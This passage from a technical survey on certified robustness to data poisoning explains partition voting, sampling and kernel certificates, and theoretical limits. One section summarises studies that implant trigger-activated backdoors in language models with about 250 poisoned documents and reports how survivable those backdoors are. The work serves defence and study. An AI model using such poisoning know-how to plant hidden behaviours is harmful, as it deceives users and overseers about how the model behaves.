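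In the first step, a record's group must not depend on the other records. If we assigned records to groups in turn, inserting one at the start would move every later record to a different group, and all k models could change. With Levine and Feizi's rule, inserting or deleting a record changes only one group and therefore at most one vote, however extreme the record is.

Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead over any rival by at most two. If 100 models vote 60 to 40, the prediction survives any ten insertions or deletions if the winner wins ties, and any nine if it doesn't. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered record may land in a different group, so the prediction is only guaranteed to survive five alterations if the winner wins ties, and four if it doesn't.

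This argument uses no derivatives, and it holds however many minima the loss has. It also works when the analyst has only the contaminated log, because the theorem covers every data set within the certified distance of the one used. If the vote on a possibly poisoned data set certifies the prediction against nine changes, and attackers made at most nine, the clean data would have given the same prediction.

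A vote among k models can't certify more than k/2 changes, so a large radius requires many models, each trained on little data, which reduces accuracy. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Models | Records per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
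|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 (0.75%) |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 (0.018%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 (0.010%) |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 (0.051%) |

On MNIST, a vote among 3,000 networks classifies 93% of images correctly, even though each network is wrong half the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder. Networks trained on all 50,000 of its images routinely exceed 90% accuracy, so voting lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points in exchange for protecting half the images against nine changes.

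The results are much better if attackers can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second method learns image features from all the images without their labels, and then trains each model on the labels in one group. The grouping doesn't depend on labels either, so a flipped label affects only one model. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote is 89.0% accurate, and the predictions for half of the test images withstand 392 flips, or 0.78% of the labels.

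*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to linked data by assigning each link to a single group based on the features of the two items it joins.

Partition voting may be close to the best possible method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if learning a task takes n clean records, a data set of N records can tolerate only about N/n bad ones. Splitting the data into groups of n gives N/n competent models, whose vote can tolerate on the order of N/n changes. If the conjecture is true, no method can beat partition voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the individual models learn from as little data as possible. That factor could still matter in practice, for example by raising the tolerable contamination from 0.1% to 1%.

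### Voting on random samples

Another approach trains many models, each on a small random sample, has them vote, and bounds the chance that a sample contains a bad record. If a share ε of the data is bad, a sample of 50 draws is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)^50. Contamination can therefore change any class's share of the vote by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^50. If the winner has 95% of the vote and its rival 5%, the prediction is safe as long as this change is below 45 percentage points, half the gap between them, which holds for ε up to about 1.19%. The radius depends on the sample size but not on the size of the full data set.

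*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) adds random noise to the sampled records. The noise can hide small alterations, so a model's vote may still be useful even if its sample contains a bad record. In one test on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, attackers could slightly alter both the training images and the test image. Certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images altered. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified almost nothing when more than 0.5% were altered.

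The benefit of the noise disappears quickly as the permitted alterations grow. In a test on all ten MNIST digits, doubling the permitted size of each alteration from 1 to 2 made the certificate barely better than the one from sampling alone. Rose and Oprea estimate the vote shares from 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

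### Measuring how hard each vote is to change

Partition voting assumes that a single bad record can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it takes to switch each model to each other class, then finds the fewest flips that can change the winner. For example, suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the leader wins ties, so an attacker has to switch three votes. If each switch takes 20 flips, the prediction survives 59 flips, while counting votes alone certifies only two flips.

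To count the flips, they treat an extremely wide network as a kernel method. With strong enough regularisation, a support vector machine gives every training record the same weight whatever its label. For two classes, the prediction is then the sign of a sum over the training records, where each record's label (+1 or −1) is multiplied by its similarity to the new input. The attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the sum until its sign changes. Sorting the records by contribution therefore gives the exact radius, as it did for deletions in a regression through the origin.

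On CIFAR-10, a vote among ten such models certified 219 flips for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, 12 models certified 356 flips and 1,200 certified 82. Both comparisons used strongly regularised kernel regression; with very weak regularisation, adding models improved the certificate. These results show that splitting the data more finely can reduce the certified radius when each model is already robust. Levine and Feizi certified 392 flips, more than the 219 here, using different models and a slightly stricter measure.

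Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model without voting. Its predictions for some CIFAR-10 images withstood 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can't certify more than 500 flips.

These proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has w units, the outputs can differ from the kernel method's by an amount of order (ln w)/√w. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 0.2 for 1,000 units, so the result is approximate for a network of ordinary width. The earlier *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same equivalence but solves a harder optimisation problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that its method is practical only for a few hundred labelled records.

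### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

We can also bound the effect of poisoned data without changing the training method. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes lower and upper limits that each trained parameter must stay within under any permitted attack. If every set of parameters within these limits gives the same prediction, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

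The limits are hard to keep tight. For example, gradient descent can estimate a mean using the loss ½(h − z)², a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at zero. Suppose the attacker can move the average of the data anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Each step moves h a tenth of the way toward that average, so h never leaves this range. But a simple interval calculation treats the h in the gradient and the h being updated as if they could differ. It combines the highest current value with the gradient for the lowest one, so the limits widen by about 10% at every step.

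| Steps | Actual range of h | Range from interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.065 | ±0.16 |
| 50 | ±0.099 | ±11.6 |
| 100 | ±0.100 | ±1,378 |

The interval limits are still correct after 100 steps, but they certify nothing useful. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the limits for networks can also become uninformative within a few training iterations, especially when there are many classes. Researchers had tested the method only on small fully connected networks.

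In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid losing information by putting the attack, every training step and the final prediction into a single optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly gives the worst attack and a proof that no other attack is worse. So far they have demonstrated this only on small models.

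### Attacks on language models

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

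For a user who can't tolerate such a backdoor, the radius is therefore at most 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If a fixed number of documents is enough to create the backdoor, the tolerable share is inversely proportional to the size of the data set. An audit that limits bad text to 0.001% would allow about 70 documents of this length in the smallest model's data but about 1,500 in the largest model's.

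Partition voting could in principle withstand 250 inserted documents, but only with a lead of about 500 votes. That would require training at least 500 language models, each on about 0.2% of the text.

Later experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, also found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold near 50 for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a different backdoor in 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 bad examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and learned it often only from about 1,000.

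Other attacks have been less successful. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried several kinds of backdoor on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern in which ones worked. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data produced the unwanted behaviour on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, but did not test whether backdoors survive the full process of turning a raw model into an assistant. Like a failed search for records to delete, these results give no lower bound on the radius.

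### When the count matters and when the share does

The two-coefficient regression from the section on flat minima shows how a fixed count can be enough. Its bad records have an input that never occurs in the clean data, so the clean records never push back. If training goes through the data once, one record at a time, with learning rate η, then K bad records move a − b from 0 to about

1 − e^(−2ηK)

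With η = 0.01, 100 bad records move it to 0.86 and 250 move it to 0.99, whether the clean data has a million records or a billion. This fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

The result changes if some clean records have the same unusual input and y = 0, because they pull a − b back towards zero. After long training, a − b settles at the bad records' share of all the records with that input. A rare trigger phrase resembles the case without such clean records. General writing quality and opinions on common subjects are closer to the case with them, so we should expect the bad records' share to matter more there.

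Two studies from 2026 agree with this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred one answer over another after training on planted discussions that favoured the first. For a 65-million-parameter model, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the training text was planted, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in the planted share thus produced only about six times the shift. If a user tolerates a five-point shift, this model's radius is below 0.01%, but linear extrapolation from the 0.1% result would put it near 0.03%.

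Instruction fine-tuning removed much of the effect, and removed more in larger models. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied overall quality instead. They trained pairs of models on clean and contaminated text and compared how well each predicted clean text. The extra loss from contamination grew roughly as a fractional power of ε, and the power changed with the model's size and the length of training. At a smooth optimum that isn't flat, the extra loss should instead grow as ε², so doubling the contamination would quadruple it.

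A smooth dependence on ε provably allows only whole-number powers, so a true fractional power means the usual assumptions have failed. Over a narrow range, a mixture of ε and ε² can also look like a fractional power. Stopping training early can produce such a mixture, but Halder and colleagues argue that early stopping doesn't explain the powers they found in stronger models. In either case, a radius measured on one model at one stage of training does not reliably predict the radius for another model or stage.

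### A limit for every deterministic learner

No choice of training method escapes one limit, which Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derive from a result about random samples called concentration of measure. Suppose a learner trained on n random records has a probability p of misclassifying a particular input, because some samples are unlucky. An attacker can then raise the probability of that error to at least 1 − s by replacing at most

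√(n · ln(1/(ps)))

records. The replacements can all be genuine and correctly labelled.

The data sets that lead to the error have total probability p. By concentration of measure, the probability of drawing a data set more than b replacements away from all of them is at most e^(−b²/n)/p. Setting this bound equal to s and solving for b gives the formula. Similarly, in 10,000 fair coin flips, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so changing about 50 flips can often turn a majority of heads into a majority of tails.

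With p and s both at 1%, the attacker needs about 680 replacements in a data set of 50,000, or 1.4%, and about 3,000 in a data set of a million, or 0.3%. If p stays fixed, the tolerable share is inversely proportional to the square root of the data set's size. The share falls more slowly than it would if a fixed number of poisoned documents were enough, but the result applies to every learner that meets the assumptions.

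The assumptions favour the attacker, who sees the whole data set before choosing what to replace and knows which input to target. The result requires the records to be independent draws from one distribution and the learner to be deterministic, although it extends to randomised learners if the bad event depends only on the training data. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but gives no practical way to find them.

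The limit also depends on p, which can fall very quickly as the data grows. Suppose 1,000 models each train on 50 independent records, and each has a 70% chance of being right about an input. Their vote is wrong with probability about e^(−90), so the formula gives a limit of about 2,200 replaced records. A typical vote of 700 to 300 certifies robustness to about 100. Doubling both the data and the number of models roughly doubles both figures, so the tolerable share stays about the same.
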